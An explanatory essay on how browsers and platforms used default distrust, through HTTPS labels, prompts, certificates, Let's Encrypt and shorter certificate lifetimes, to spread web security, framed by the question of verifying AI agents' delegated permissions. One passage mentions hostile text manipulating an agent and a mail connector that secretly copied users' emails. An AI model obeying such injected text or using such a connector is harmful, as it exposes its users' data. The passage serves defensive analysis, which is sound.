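# Default distrust by browsers and platforms, and what it suggests for AI agents

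## What default distrust is, and why security spreads slowly without it

Default distrust is the practice of treating a website, program, message or request as unsafe unless it passes a stated check. Over about fifteen years, the companies behind the main browsers, operating systems, app stores and mail services have used it to make optional security measures common, mostly without laws requiring them. Each company is a gatekeeper because most traffic of some kind passes through its software or network, so it can warn about, limit or refuse whatever fails the check. Websites, payment networks and cloud providers now face a similar choice about AI agents, which browse, buy or call software services for a person or organization. They could require an agent to prove that it has permission to act.

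Unencrypted web pages show how much a browser's default can change. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has no encryption of its own, so anyone on the path between a site and its visitor can read or alter a page. In December 2014, Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Internet Explorer opened such pages without warning. That month Chris Palmer of Google circulated a Chromium proposal to change this, *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*. The proposal started from the observation that the only pages certain never to trigger a warning were those with no security at all. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that Chrome now asks the user for permission before connecting to an unencrypted page, even if the page itself has not changed.

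### From a label to a refusal

The mildest form of default distrust is a label, such as the words "Not Secure" in Chrome's address bar. The page still works, and the visitor can miss or ignore the label. DeBlasio and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. An HTTP address that redirects immediately is never on screen long enough to show a label, and on any page the label appears only after the browser has already exposed the user's data.

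A gatekeeper can apply somewhat more force by withholding features, so that a page loads but something on it does not work. For example, Chrome blocks unencrypted requests from a page loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated form of HTTP. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes an awkward side effect. Devices on a home network usually have only HTTP, so manufacturers whose setup pages had to reach such devices kept those pages on HTTP too. Chrome has since added a permission that lets an HTTPS page make the connection if the user agrees.

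A prompt that the user can bypass goes further, because it interrupts everyone who sees it. Chrome's prompt has buttons to continue or go back, and some visitors will go back.

The last form of default distrust is refusal. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates on which HTTPS depends, and forged certificates for major websites. The major browser makers withdrew their trust from the company within days of each other (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024, *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*). Their browsers then rejected DigiNotar's certificates, including legitimate ones.

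### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of these checks rest on the key pair, a piece of mathematics from the 1970s. A key pair consists of two related numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be feasible with known methods.

To sign a file, the owner's software reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and the test fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this file.

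All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and gatekeepers revise which keys they consider strong enough. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome intends to stop trusting ECDSA P-256, a common type of key, when certificate issuers use it, starting March 15, 2027. The change is part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

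A signature doesn't identify the person or organization that holds the key. An impostor can generate a key pair and publish the public half under a bank's name. The remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, such as a web domain or a software publisher. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, traces the idea to a 1978 proposal. A certificate authority, or CA, checks the applicant and signs the statement with its own private key.

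That leaves the question of why anyone should believe the CA. Often another CA has signed the CA's own certificate. This chain of signatures ends at a root CA, which signs its own certificate. A browser accepts a root CA because the maker of the browser or operating system has put it on a list called a root store. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google each keep one. Netscape set the pattern in September 1995, when it shipped its Navigator 2 browser with a set of root CAs included, and Mueller concludes that browser makers have been the "true root authorities" of the web ever since.

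When someone opens a bank's website over HTTPS, the browser works through these steps in a fraction of a second:

1. It receives the site's certificate, usually together with the certificate of the CA that signed it.
2. It compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar, and checks that the certificate has not expired.
3. It verifies each signature up the chain until it reaches a root CA in its root store.
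4. It checks a signature that the site's server has just made on fresh data, which proves that the server holds the private key belonging to the certificate.

If a step fails, the visitor sees a warning instead of the bank's site. Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that others can check who published it and whether it has been altered. It uses the same parts, with the publisher's name in place of the domain.

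### What passing a check proves

Authentication checks who or what is making a request, and authorization checks whether the requester is allowed to do what it requests. Passing both checks does not show that the requester will behave well.

A web certificate provides a narrow kind of authentication. For the most basic type, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain. Grindal and colleagues point out that an attacker who had gained control of a domain by fraud would pass this test just as the rightful owner would. A swindler who registers a new domain also passes, and visitors' connections to the fraudulent site are then properly encrypted. HTTPS protects visitors from people on the path between them and the site, but it doesn't check whether the site is honest.

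Authorization matters more once an AI agent makes the request, because the agent uses somebody else's authority. Delegation is the limited permission to act that a person or organization gives it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system in such a way that third parties can verify:

- that the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent;
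- that it acts on behalf of a specific human user;
- that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

One of their examples is buying a flight. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only if the agent is reliable and nobody tricks it. Or the user could authorize the agent to buy from particular booking services, with the card stored securely and an explicit spending limit that does not depend on the agent's judgment.

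Services often cannot verify even the first of the three conditions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, reports that an agent's actions often look the same as its user's. When an agent logs in with its user's password, the service authenticates it as the user and has no separate record of what the user allowed.

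None of the three conditions covers good conduct. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, consider authentication and authorization essential for agents but unlikely to be sufficient, partly because hostile text can manipulate the model inside an agent that has every permission it needs. They also cite an unofficial connector between agents and the email service Postmark, which worked as expected for 15 versions before its developer added hidden code that copied emails to an outside server. The people who installed it had given it access to their mail, so checking its permissions would not have revealed the problem.

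### Why each site waits for the others

A check can work well and still go largely unused for decades. The technical parts of HTTPS were in place by the late 1990s, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it was still used mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it, and that half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default in 2017.

Security spreads slowly largely because site owners pay for it while visitors get most of the benefit. The owner pays for the certificate and the staff time, and risks breaking something that works. Visitors gain protection for passwords and reading habits that would otherwise be open to strangers. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares insecure computers to air pollution, since the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences. It also explains that the value of a protection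 may depend on how many others have adopted it, so the first adopters may put in more than they get back. If everyone waits for others to go first, nobody deploys it. Together these obstacles create a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all adopted the measure, but each has reason to hold back.

DNSSEC, for example, adds signatures to the directory that turns domain names into network addresses, but those signatures do little unless the software that looks up addresses checks them. ICANN, which administers the top of the directory, has required DNSSEC since 2014 for every new generic top-level domain (the generic group includes .com and .bank). By Mueller's count, 96% of generic top-level domains now have it. One level down, where ordinary organizations register their names, only 4.7% of 209 million names had it in 2025. The requirement cannot explain the whole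 gap, because companies that run top-level domains also have far more technical skill than the average website owner. Still, low adoption is to be expected when DNSSEC takes effort to set up and hardly anyone requires it.

Some security tools have spread without a gatekeeper. Anderson and Moore mention SSH, for encrypted remote logins, and IPsec, for encrypted links between networks. A firm that installed either one benefited immediately inside its own network, whatever other firms did. Public websites had little or no such incentive to adopt security, but a gatekeeper's penalty can provide one.

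In an invented example, a small online shop gets 120,000 visits a year and earns half a dollar of profit per visit. Moving to HTTPS would cost the shop 600 dollars a year. It would save the shop 100 dollars in expected damage and its visitors 2,000 dollars in expected fraud. The total benefit is more than three times the cost, but the shop receives only 100 dollars of it, so it stays on HTTP.

Now suppose that a browser with 60% of the visits shows a prompt before the shop's pages, and that 5% of the people who see it turn back. The shop loses 120,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 3,600 visits, worth 1,800 dollars. Moving to HTTPS would now save it 1,900 dollars a year, for the same 600. In general, a site has reason to comply when

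own benefit + (visits × browser's share × fraction who leave × profit per visit) > cost of compliance.

| Invented case | Visits lost per year | What HTTPS is worth to the shop | Choice at a cost of 600 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 100 dollars | Stay on HTTP |
| Label; 0.2% leave; browser has 60% of visits | 144 | 172 dollars | Stay on HTTP |
| Prompt; 5% leave; browser has 60% of visits | 3,600 | 1,900 dollars | Move to HTTPS |
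| Prompt; 5% leave; browser has 5% of visits | 300 | 250 dollars | Stay on HTTP |

The same prompt from a minor browser changes nothing, so it matters a great deal who controls access to users. The cost of moving matters too. If it were 80 dollars instead of 600, the shop would move without any penalty. In the actual history of HTTPS, the penalty for not moving rose and the cost of moving fell. Bucknall and colleagues credit browser warnings, cheaper and simpler certificates, and a US government requirement that all federal websites support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

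Real companies rarely do this calculation. When Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic, they found that for many, moving to HTTPS was not especially hard but had not received attention. A warning may work on such companies by getting someone to look at the problem.

Penalties also carry a risk for the gatekeeper. Grindal and colleagues observe that a browser that warns constantly may drive its users to a laxer one. Browser makers therefore have a reason to tighten their rules together, and to wait until most sites already comply, when a strict rule interrupts few people.

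### Private rules and public law

Governments tried to build this system first. A Utah law of March 1995 gave a state agency the role of root CA, with power to license private ones, and Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws on the same model. Meanwhile, companies such as VeriSign sold certificates under ordinary contracts, and Netscape chose its own roots. Mueller shows how quickly this private arrangement displaced the public plans. A new browser default reaches users in almost every country with the next update, and a site owner who objects has to persuade the company. A law, by contrast, applies within a territory after a legislature has debated it, and people can usually challenge it in court. DeNardis and Musiani (2016), in *Governance by Infrastructure*, describe a shift from governing the internet's infrastructure to governing by means of it, with implications for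 civil liberties, surveillance and censorship. Grindal and colleagues are less worried about browsers. They argue that browser makers want a web that people trust, and gain nothing from arbitrary exclusions because they do not sell certificates. This is a fair point about motives, though their own paper names a Google service among the CAs that supply the market. The argument would also be less reassuring where a gatekeeper competes directly with the businesses it checks.

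## Browser warnings and the move to HTTPS

Google, which runs the dominant search engine as well as Chrome, first favored HTTPS through search. In August 2014, it began ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in its results. According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the preference affected fewer than 1% of searches and carried less weight than the quality of a page's content. Google added that it might strengthen the preference after giving site owners time to switch.

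That December, Palmer proposed marking HTTP pages as non-secure. The provisional timetable used adoption thresholds instead of dates. Chrome would call HTTP pages "dubious" once HTTPS passed 65% of use and "non-secure" at 75%. At 85%, it would stop marking HTTPS pages as secure, since they would by then be the norm. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reproduces the timetable in its February 2018 post *HTTPS or bust*.

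### From withheld features to a label on every page

In February 2015, Joel Weinberger of Google proposed withdrawing several features from HTTP pages, including geolocation, full-screen display, and access to the camera and microphone. Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages the visitor's location in April 2016. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, went further in January 2018 and reserved all new web features for secure pages. These restrictions put pressure only on sites that needed the features. A video-call service had to move to HTTPS, but a shop that only displayed its catalog could stay on HTTP without losing anything.

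Labels affected the shop too. Until 2017 Chrome gave HTTP pages a neutral icon, which did not reflect their "true lack of security", as Schechter (2016), in *Moving towards a more secure web*, put it. Chrome then introduced the words "Not secure" in stages:

- From January 2017, the label appeared on HTTP pages with password or credit card fields.
- From October 2017, it also appeared when a user typed anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode, Chrome's private browsing mode.
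- From July 2018, it appeared on all HTTP pages.

Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* listed two more changes planned for that autumn. Chrome would drop the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages, and it would turn the "Not secure" label red when someone typed into an HTTP page.

The slow pace was based on research into how people react to warnings. Schechter cited studies showing that users do not perceive a missing "secure" icon as a warning, so leaving HTTP pages unlabeled was not enough. But users also stop noticing warnings that appear too often, and labeling every HTTP page in September 2016 would have put a warning on a little under half of desktop page loads.

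Users often took the lock icon on HTTPS pages as a sign that the site was trustworthy, when it showed only that the connection was secure. In a study that Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark of the Chrome team reported in July 2021, only 11% of participants could correctly identify what the icon meant.

### From a label to a question

Panditrao and colleagues also announced an optional setting for people who wanted stronger protection. Chrome would try HTTPS for every page and show a full-page warning if a site didn't support it. Google later said the setting, now called "Always Use Secure Connections", dates from 2022.

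In 2023 Chrome took over from site owners some of the work of moving visitors to HTTPS. Many sites supported HTTPS but still received visitors over HTTP, for example through old links. Thompson (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed that Chrome try HTTPS first even when a link began with "http://", and silently fall back to HTTP if that failed. Chrome began testing the change on 1% of ordinary users in July and started rolling it out to everyone in October. Thompson reported that the trial produced a "substantial decrease" in unencrypted page requests, but gave no figure, and that pages loaded no more slowly on Chrome's standard measures.

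In the same discussion, an employee of a mobile payment company complained that customers now saw a security warning during a process that used to be automatic, which "scares a lot of people". The employee explained that some European phone networks identify customers by adding information to their unencrypted web requests. This lets a site recognize a customer without a login, but it only works over HTTP. HTTPS is meant to stop networks from altering traffic this way, so the complaint is partly evidence that the upgrade worked.

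Another participant described a more accidental failure. Some company networks use a proxy, an intermediary that completes a secure connection with the browser before it contacts the website. If the website's own HTTPS is broken, Chrome doesn't fall back to HTTP because it has already recorded a successful connection. The user gets an error page, although the site would have opened over HTTP.

When a site didn't support HTTPS, the browser fell back to HTTP and users still got only the label as a warning. By August 2023 Google was calling the label "insufficient" (9to5Google, 2023). DeBlasio and colleagues give three reasons for replacing it with a question: people overlook it, it misses immediate redirects, and it appears too late. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the largest remaining sources of HTTP traffic used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. Users never saw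 those requests, but an attacker on the network needs only one of them to send the browser somewhere else.

Google introduced the question gradually as well. It first tried the setting on a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. In April 2026, it extended the setting to the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stricter protection mode. On October 21, 2026, Google announced that the setting was on by default for everyone. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome is the first browser to do this and that Google hopes others will follow.

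### What Chrome does when a site lacks HTTPS

When someone follows a link or types an address, Chrome now works as follows:

1. It tries to connect over HTTPS, even if the address begins with "http://".
2. If the site responds properly, the page opens and the user notices nothing.
3. If the attempt fails, Chrome checks whether the address is private or the user has recently approved the site. In either case it opens the page over HTTP, with the "Not secure" label.
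4. Otherwise it stops before connecting and tells the user that the site doesn't support a secure connection. The user can continue or go back.
5. If the user continues, Chrome opens the page and remembers the approval.

In the 2023 version of the upgrade, an attempt failed if it hit a network error or a redirect loop, or if it got no response within three seconds. The prompt describes the dangers and offers tips for a safer visit, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*. Users can turn off the prompts in Chrome's security settings.

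Private addresses are exempt because sites that use them usually cannot get a certificate. Many home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, and many companies have an internal site called "intranet". No single person or organization owns these names, so a certificate authority cannot verify an owner. The danger is also smaller, since an attacker would have to be on the same home or office network. Users can choose a stricter version of the setting that also warns about private addresses.

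After a user approves a site, Chrome asks again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. Thompson and colleagues estimate that if Chrome warned about every HTTP page, users would see a warning on about one in 50 navigations (pages opened by a link or a typed address). That is often enough to bring back the problem of people no longer noticing warnings.

In the Chrome 141 experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. The first figures from the full launch are lower. Pogorelec reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, fewer than 1% see three or more, and warnings are less frequent on phones. These figures measure how often people see warnings, but not the share who turn back at the prompt, which a site owner would most want to know.

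### How far HTTPS spread, and who lagged

HTTPS accounted for roughly 30–45% of Chrome navigations in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, according to Thompson and colleagues. After that the figure barely changed. The 95–99% range may be slightly high for 2020, because Panditrao and colleagues still gave the figure as "90%+" on most operating systems in 2021.

Much of what remained was traffic to private addresses. Thompson and colleagues give shares for October 2025 with and without it:

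| Operating system | HTTPS share, all sites | HTTPS share, public sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 84% | nearly 97% |
| Windows | 95% | 98% |
| Mac | not given | over 99% |
| Android | not given | over 99% |

Early HTTPS adoption figures need careful reading because browser makers counted different things. In a December 2014 exchange quoted in a message from Bentzel of the Chrome team, Palmer put HTTPS at roughly 58% of Chrome's navigations, while Monica Chew of Mozilla put it at about 33% of page views in the test version of Firefox. Palmer's figure is higher than the range Google now gives for 2015.

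*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 study by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives a likely reason for much of the gap. Clicking around Facebook can change the address without loading a new page. If each such click counts as a page load, an hour on Facebook adds many HTTPS loads instead of one. In February 2017, counting such clicks raised the HTTPS share of page loads in desktop Chrome by about 20 percentage points.

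Felt and colleagues combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of about a million websites. More popular sites were more likely to support HTTPS. Of the 100 most visited sites, 87% supported it, compared with 60% of the top 10,000 and 40% of the whole million. Only 10% of the million used HTTPS by default, automatically sending HTTP visitors to the secure version.

HTTPS use on Android lagged behind desktop computers, and people using Chrome on Android spent more time on HTTP pages than on HTTPS ones. Felt and colleagues suspected that this was because phone owners used apps for search and social networking, so a larger share of their browsing was on small sites, where HTTPS was rarer.

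Low HTTPS use in East Asia was harder to explain. On Windows, HTTPS made up 63% of Chrome page loads in the United States but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea, leaving out the Facebook kind of click. Internet censorship might account for low use in China, but not in Japan or South Korea. Felt and colleagues listed less concern about privacy, old infrastructure at popular sites, and laws on cryptography as possible causes to investigate. Wealth did not seem to matter much, since India was slightly ahead of Germany. The number of sites supporting HTTPS did not explain the pattern either. Of the 100 most popular sites in South Korea, 75% supported it, a higher share than in France, even though people in France used HTTPS far more. People spend much of their time on a handful of sites, so those sites can affect overall HTTPS use more than all the others.

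Felt and colleagues also expected in the study that top sites would be almost entirely on HTTPS within a year and a half, and that less popular ones would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough. Seventeen months later, in July 2018, Google counted 83 of the top 100 sites with HTTPS as their default, up from 37 two years earlier, so the forecast for top sites was slightly optimistic.

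### How much the warnings contributed

Cloudflare's post lists the main events of these years alongside the share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS at the time. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Period | Events | HTTPS share | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2014 | Google's search preference; free certificates from Cloudflare | 31.7% to 32.3% | 0.1 points |
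| December 2014 to December 2015 | Palmer's proposal; plans to withhold features | 32.3% to 39.5% | 0.6 points |
| December 2015 to January 2017 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public; Apple announces an encryption rule for apps; Chrome announces labels | 39.5% to 51.9% | 0.9 points |
| January 2017 to February 2018 | First "Not secure" labels; extension in October 2017 | 51.9% to 69.7% | 1.5 points |

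The search preference had little visible effect in its first four months. Growth in HTTPS use was fastest in the year after the first labels, but it had already been speeding up, and there are several other possible explanations. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had shown that the US National Security Agency was collecting unencrypted traffic. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, had over 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Hosting companies such as Squarespace were adding HTTPS for their customers, which could move many sites with little work by their owners.

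The data cover too few dates to show when growth in the HTTPS share changed pace. Site owners could prepare for the label once it was announced in September 2016, so growth may have sped up before the label appeared. From that month to January 2017 the share grew by 1.5 points a month, as fast as in the following year. But it had been flat over the summer, and Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use dips during holidays among some groups of users. Measured from June, growth before the first label was only 0.9 points a month.

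Felt and colleagues credited Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms for the growth of HTTPS among less popular sites. For the top sites, they credited public demand and the wish to use features available only over HTTPS. This gives browsers some of the credit, but for withholding features rather than for warnings. The data end in February 2017, within weeks of Chrome's first label, so the researchers could not have seen much of the labels' effect.

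Better evidence comes from the pages that the first label targeted. Schechter (2017) reported in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* that the fraction of desktop Chrome navigations to HTTP pages with password or card fields had fallen by 23% in the roughly three months since January. Over the same period, the HTTP share of all Firefox page loads fell from 48.1% to 43.7%, a relative decline of about 9%. If the two browsers are comparable, use of the labeled pages fell more than twice as fast as use of HTTP pages in general. However, the browsers may not be comparable, and owners of login pages had the most reason to move to HTTPS even without the label. Firefox also began warning about passwords on HTTP pages in early 2017, so even the difference between the two declines cannot be attributed to Chrome's label alone.

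HTTPS adoption also affected the timing of the warnings. Palmer's thresholds tied each warning to the level of HTTPS use, and Schechter defended the July 2018 date on the ground that use would be high enough by then. Warnings and high adoption would therefore have arrived together even if the warnings had no effect. Nobody kept a comparison group of websites free of labels to see how many would have moved to HTTPS without them. A browser maker can show a label to a random 1% of users and measure their reactions, but this doesn't measure the effect on site owners, who respond to what all their visitors see.

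The warnings probably sped up the move, mainly by giving site owners a reason to switch when switching had recently become cheap. That would also explain how the label could matter even though many visitors overlooked it, since an owner only had to see it once on the company's own pages. In February 2018 more than half of the desktop requests reaching Cloudflare's network came from Chrome, so few owners could dismiss the label as affecting only a minor browser. But its effect was limited. The label stayed on every HTTP page after July 2018, yet the remaining HTTP traffic hardly shrank from about 2020.

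### Old and unmaintained sites

Owners of simple sites objected to Chrome's plan to label every HTTP page "not secure." Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Chrome To Mark All HTTP Sites Not Secure* (2018) pointed out that even a static page that asks visitors for nothing would get the label. Someone reading an old recipe or a list of local birds on such a page enters no password that could be stolen.

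Cloudflare replied that visitors are at risk even if the page is harmless, because someone on the network can track them or insert advertisements. Thompson and colleagues add malware to these risks, and note that attackers have already used HTTP connections to compromise particular targets' devices. Another Cloudflare blog post argued that the sites whose owners question the need for HTTPS tend to be the ones that could switch in five minutes. Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it offers the service that makes the switch so quick, but the estimate is reasonable for many small sites.

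If nobody maintains a site, nobody will make even a five-minute fix. The owner may have died or lost the password, while the pages remain useful. Chrome does not block such a site, and a reader who continues past the prompt gets the same page as before. However, the two-week rule helps an old archive less than a busy site. Regular visitors approve a site once and can then forget about the prompt, but much of an archive's audience arrives through a search and never returns. Nearly all of those readers will see the prompt.

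## Let's Encrypt: free, automatic certificates

Before the nonprofit certificate authority (CA) Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, few small sites could switch to HTTPS in five minutes, because a site owner usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), an account written partly by the project's founders, reports that the five largest CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate in 2015. A wildcard certificate, which covers a domain's subdomains, averaged $766. One CA, StartCom, gave noncommercial sites free certificates but charged to revoke them, or cancel them before they expired. That became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to revoke their certificates.

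The work was an obstacle too. A site's owner had to generate a key pair with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay, and sometimes wait for days. Installing the certificate then often took more than an hour, and the owner had to repeat the process when it expired, usually after about a year. Zakir Durumeric and three co-authors found in 2013 that only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers were set up correctly, and that about 20% of trusted certificates expired before their owners renewed them. Customers of shared hosting companies, which run many small sites on the same servers, often couldn't turn on HTTPS at all.

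In these conditions, a browser warning against HTTP would have been hard to defend. Aas writes in *Milestone* that less than 40% of page loads used HTTPS when Let's Encrypt opened, so the warning would have appeared on most pages. It would have penalized hobbyists for not buying a certificate, and some hosting customers for something they couldn't change.

### A nonprofit certificate authority

Let's Encrypt began as two separate projects. In 2012, Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, led work on a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led work on a free CA at Mozilla. The groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run the service. They made it a nonprofit because they thought having no owners or profit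 motive would help it serve the public over the long term. The first five sponsors were Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust (Let's Encrypt, 2025).

The new CA also needed browsers to accept its certificates. Even after a root store adds a new root certificate, years can pass before most Android phones have it. ISRG considered buying an existing root for an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but never completed a purchase. Instead, IdenTrust, an established CA, agreed in October 2014 to sign Let's Encrypt's CA certificate, so that browsers that trusted IdenTrust would also accept certificates from Let's Encrypt. By August 2018, all the major root stores had accepted ISRG's own root.

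Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates that existing browsers already accepted, so a site benefited as soon as it installed one. DANE, a 2012 standard, lets site owners vouch for their keys through DNSSEC, but it doesn't help visitors until browsers support it, so sites had little reason to adopt it first. Browser makers, in turn, had little reason to support it while hardly any sites used it. In 2019, Aas and colleagues found essentially no sites using DANE and no major browser supporting it.

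ISRG spent about 3 million dollars in 2018, two-thirds of it on staff. That is about two cents for each of the 155 million domain names that had a valid Let's Encrypt certificate at the start of 2019, not counting donated services. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of the funding.

### How software obtains a certificate

The service is cheap because no employee handles individual applications. Software on the website's server communicates directly with software at the CA, using a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published ACME as a standard in 2019.

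Suppose that an invented bookshop wants a certificate for heronbooks.example. The owner installs Certbot, a free ACME program from EFF, which then works through these steps:

1. **Account key.** Certbot generates a key pair and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt. It signs later requests with the private key, so Let's Encrypt can recognize the account without a password.
2. **Order.** Certbot asks for a certificate for heronbooks.example.
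3. **Challenge.** Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, called a token, and a list of ways to prove control of the domain. Certbot chooses the HTTP challenge. It puts a file containing the token at a prescribed address on the bookshop's site and reports that the file is ready.
4. **Check.** Let's Encrypt requests the file from heronbooks.example. If the file contains the right token, Let's Encrypt records that this account may obtain certificates for the domain.
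5. **Signed request.** Certbot sends a certificate signing request. This contains the public half of a second key pair, which the website will use for HTTPS, and a signature made with the private half. The private key stays on the bookshop's server.
6. **Issuance.** Let's Encrypt signs a certificate that binds heronbooks.example to the website's public key. Certbot installs it and adjusts the server's settings.
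7. **Renewal.** Before the certificate expires, Certbot orders a new one from the same account. ACME has no separate renewal procedure.

The challenge works because an outsider cannot normally put a file on the bookshop's site, and nobody can prepare the file before knowing the token. Over 90 days in 2019, applicants used the HTTP challenge for 86% of successful checks. Another 13% used the DNS challenge, in which the applicant puts the random value in the domain's directory records. Let's Encrypt requires this method for wildcard certificates because anyone who controls those records can create any subdomain.

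However, a site applying for its first certificate has no trusted key to prove its identity, so an attacker who can reroute the CA's request can answer in the site's place and receive a valid certificate. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was testing a defense that repeats the check from several networks and requires a strong majority of the attempts to succeed. This makes an attack harder, but Aas and colleagues conceded that there may be no easy solution.

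In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found a different failure, in which customers of some shared hosting providers could pass one type of challenge for domains they did not control. Let's Encrypt disabled that challenge immediately, then allowed it only for a few providers without the flaw, and eventually replaced it.

### HTTPS for millions of sites at once

Free certificates and automation depended on each other. A small nonprofit could not have paid people to check millions of applications, and hosting companies would have struggled to automate a process that required a payment for each site. With free certificates, a host could build ACME into its systems and turn on HTTPS for its customers without the customers having to do anything.

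By 2019, around 200 hosting providers had done so, including Squarespace, WordPress and OVH. Unified Layer, a sister company of the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator, hosted the most sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, nearly 34 million, or 27% of those publicly reachable. This also changed who had to respond to browser warnings, since a few hundred companies could now make the switch for millions of site owners.

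By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. It had more valid certificates than all other CAs combined, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in the test version of Firefox. Among sites with HTTPS, it supplied certificates to 35% of the top million but only 5% of the top 1,000.

Let's Encrypt therefore probably made only a modest direct contribution to the rise in encrypted page loads, because large sites receive most visits and mostly used other CAs. Even among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used HTTPS with another CA. Let's Encrypt mainly helped small sites, which could now comply at little or no cost. Without that, labeling every HTTP page would have been much harder to justify. In the annual report of ISRG (2025), Rescorla similarly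 says that once certificates are cheap and easy, "people don't really have any excuse not to encrypt."

According to the same report, the number of websites with Let's Encrypt certificates rose from 492 million to 762 million in about a year, and the total number of certificates issued since 2015 passed seven billion. In late September 2025, Let's Encrypt issued more than ten million certificates in a day for the first time. It believes its present growth comes essentially from growth in the web as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with a 55% rise in about a year, so some of the added sites may have switched from other CAs.

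### Certificates that expire sooner

When Let's Encrypt launched, its certificates lasted 90 days, while most CAs sold certificates that lasted a year or more. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for owners who still had to renew by hand.

The rest of the industry is now moving to even shorter lifetimes. The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and companies whose software relies on certificates. Its *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum for most certificates from 39 months to 825 days, and a later rule cut it to 398 days. In April 2025 the members voted to reduce it to 47 days by 2029. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 CAs in favor, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

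The table combines the industry schedule from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) with the dates from Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

| Starting date | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
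| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Let's Encrypt customers can already choose 45-day certificates, or certificates that last only six days.

One reason for shorter lifetimes is that the facts in a certificate go out of date. If the bookshop sells its domain, it may still hold a valid certificate and key for a name that now belongs to someone else. The CA can revoke the certificate, but browsers do not always detect this. A browser could query the CA about each site, but this also revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt closed its service for these queries in August 2025. An expiry date avoids both problems because the browser can read it in the certificate itself.

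Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to retire old cryptography. Chrome's plan to stop trusting CAs' P-256 keys in March 2027 will be an early example. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) estimates that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from a CA with such a key. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will change over at an ordinary renewal. If certificates still lasted 39 months, many owners would have to replace theirs early or lose visitors to a full-page warning.

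With lifetimes this short, anyone with more than a few certificates has to automate renewal in practice. Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects sites to renew 45-day certificates at around day 30. A company with 200 certificates would then have to install about 2,400 a year instead of the 200 it installed when each lasted a year, which would be more than a full-time job if each took an hour.

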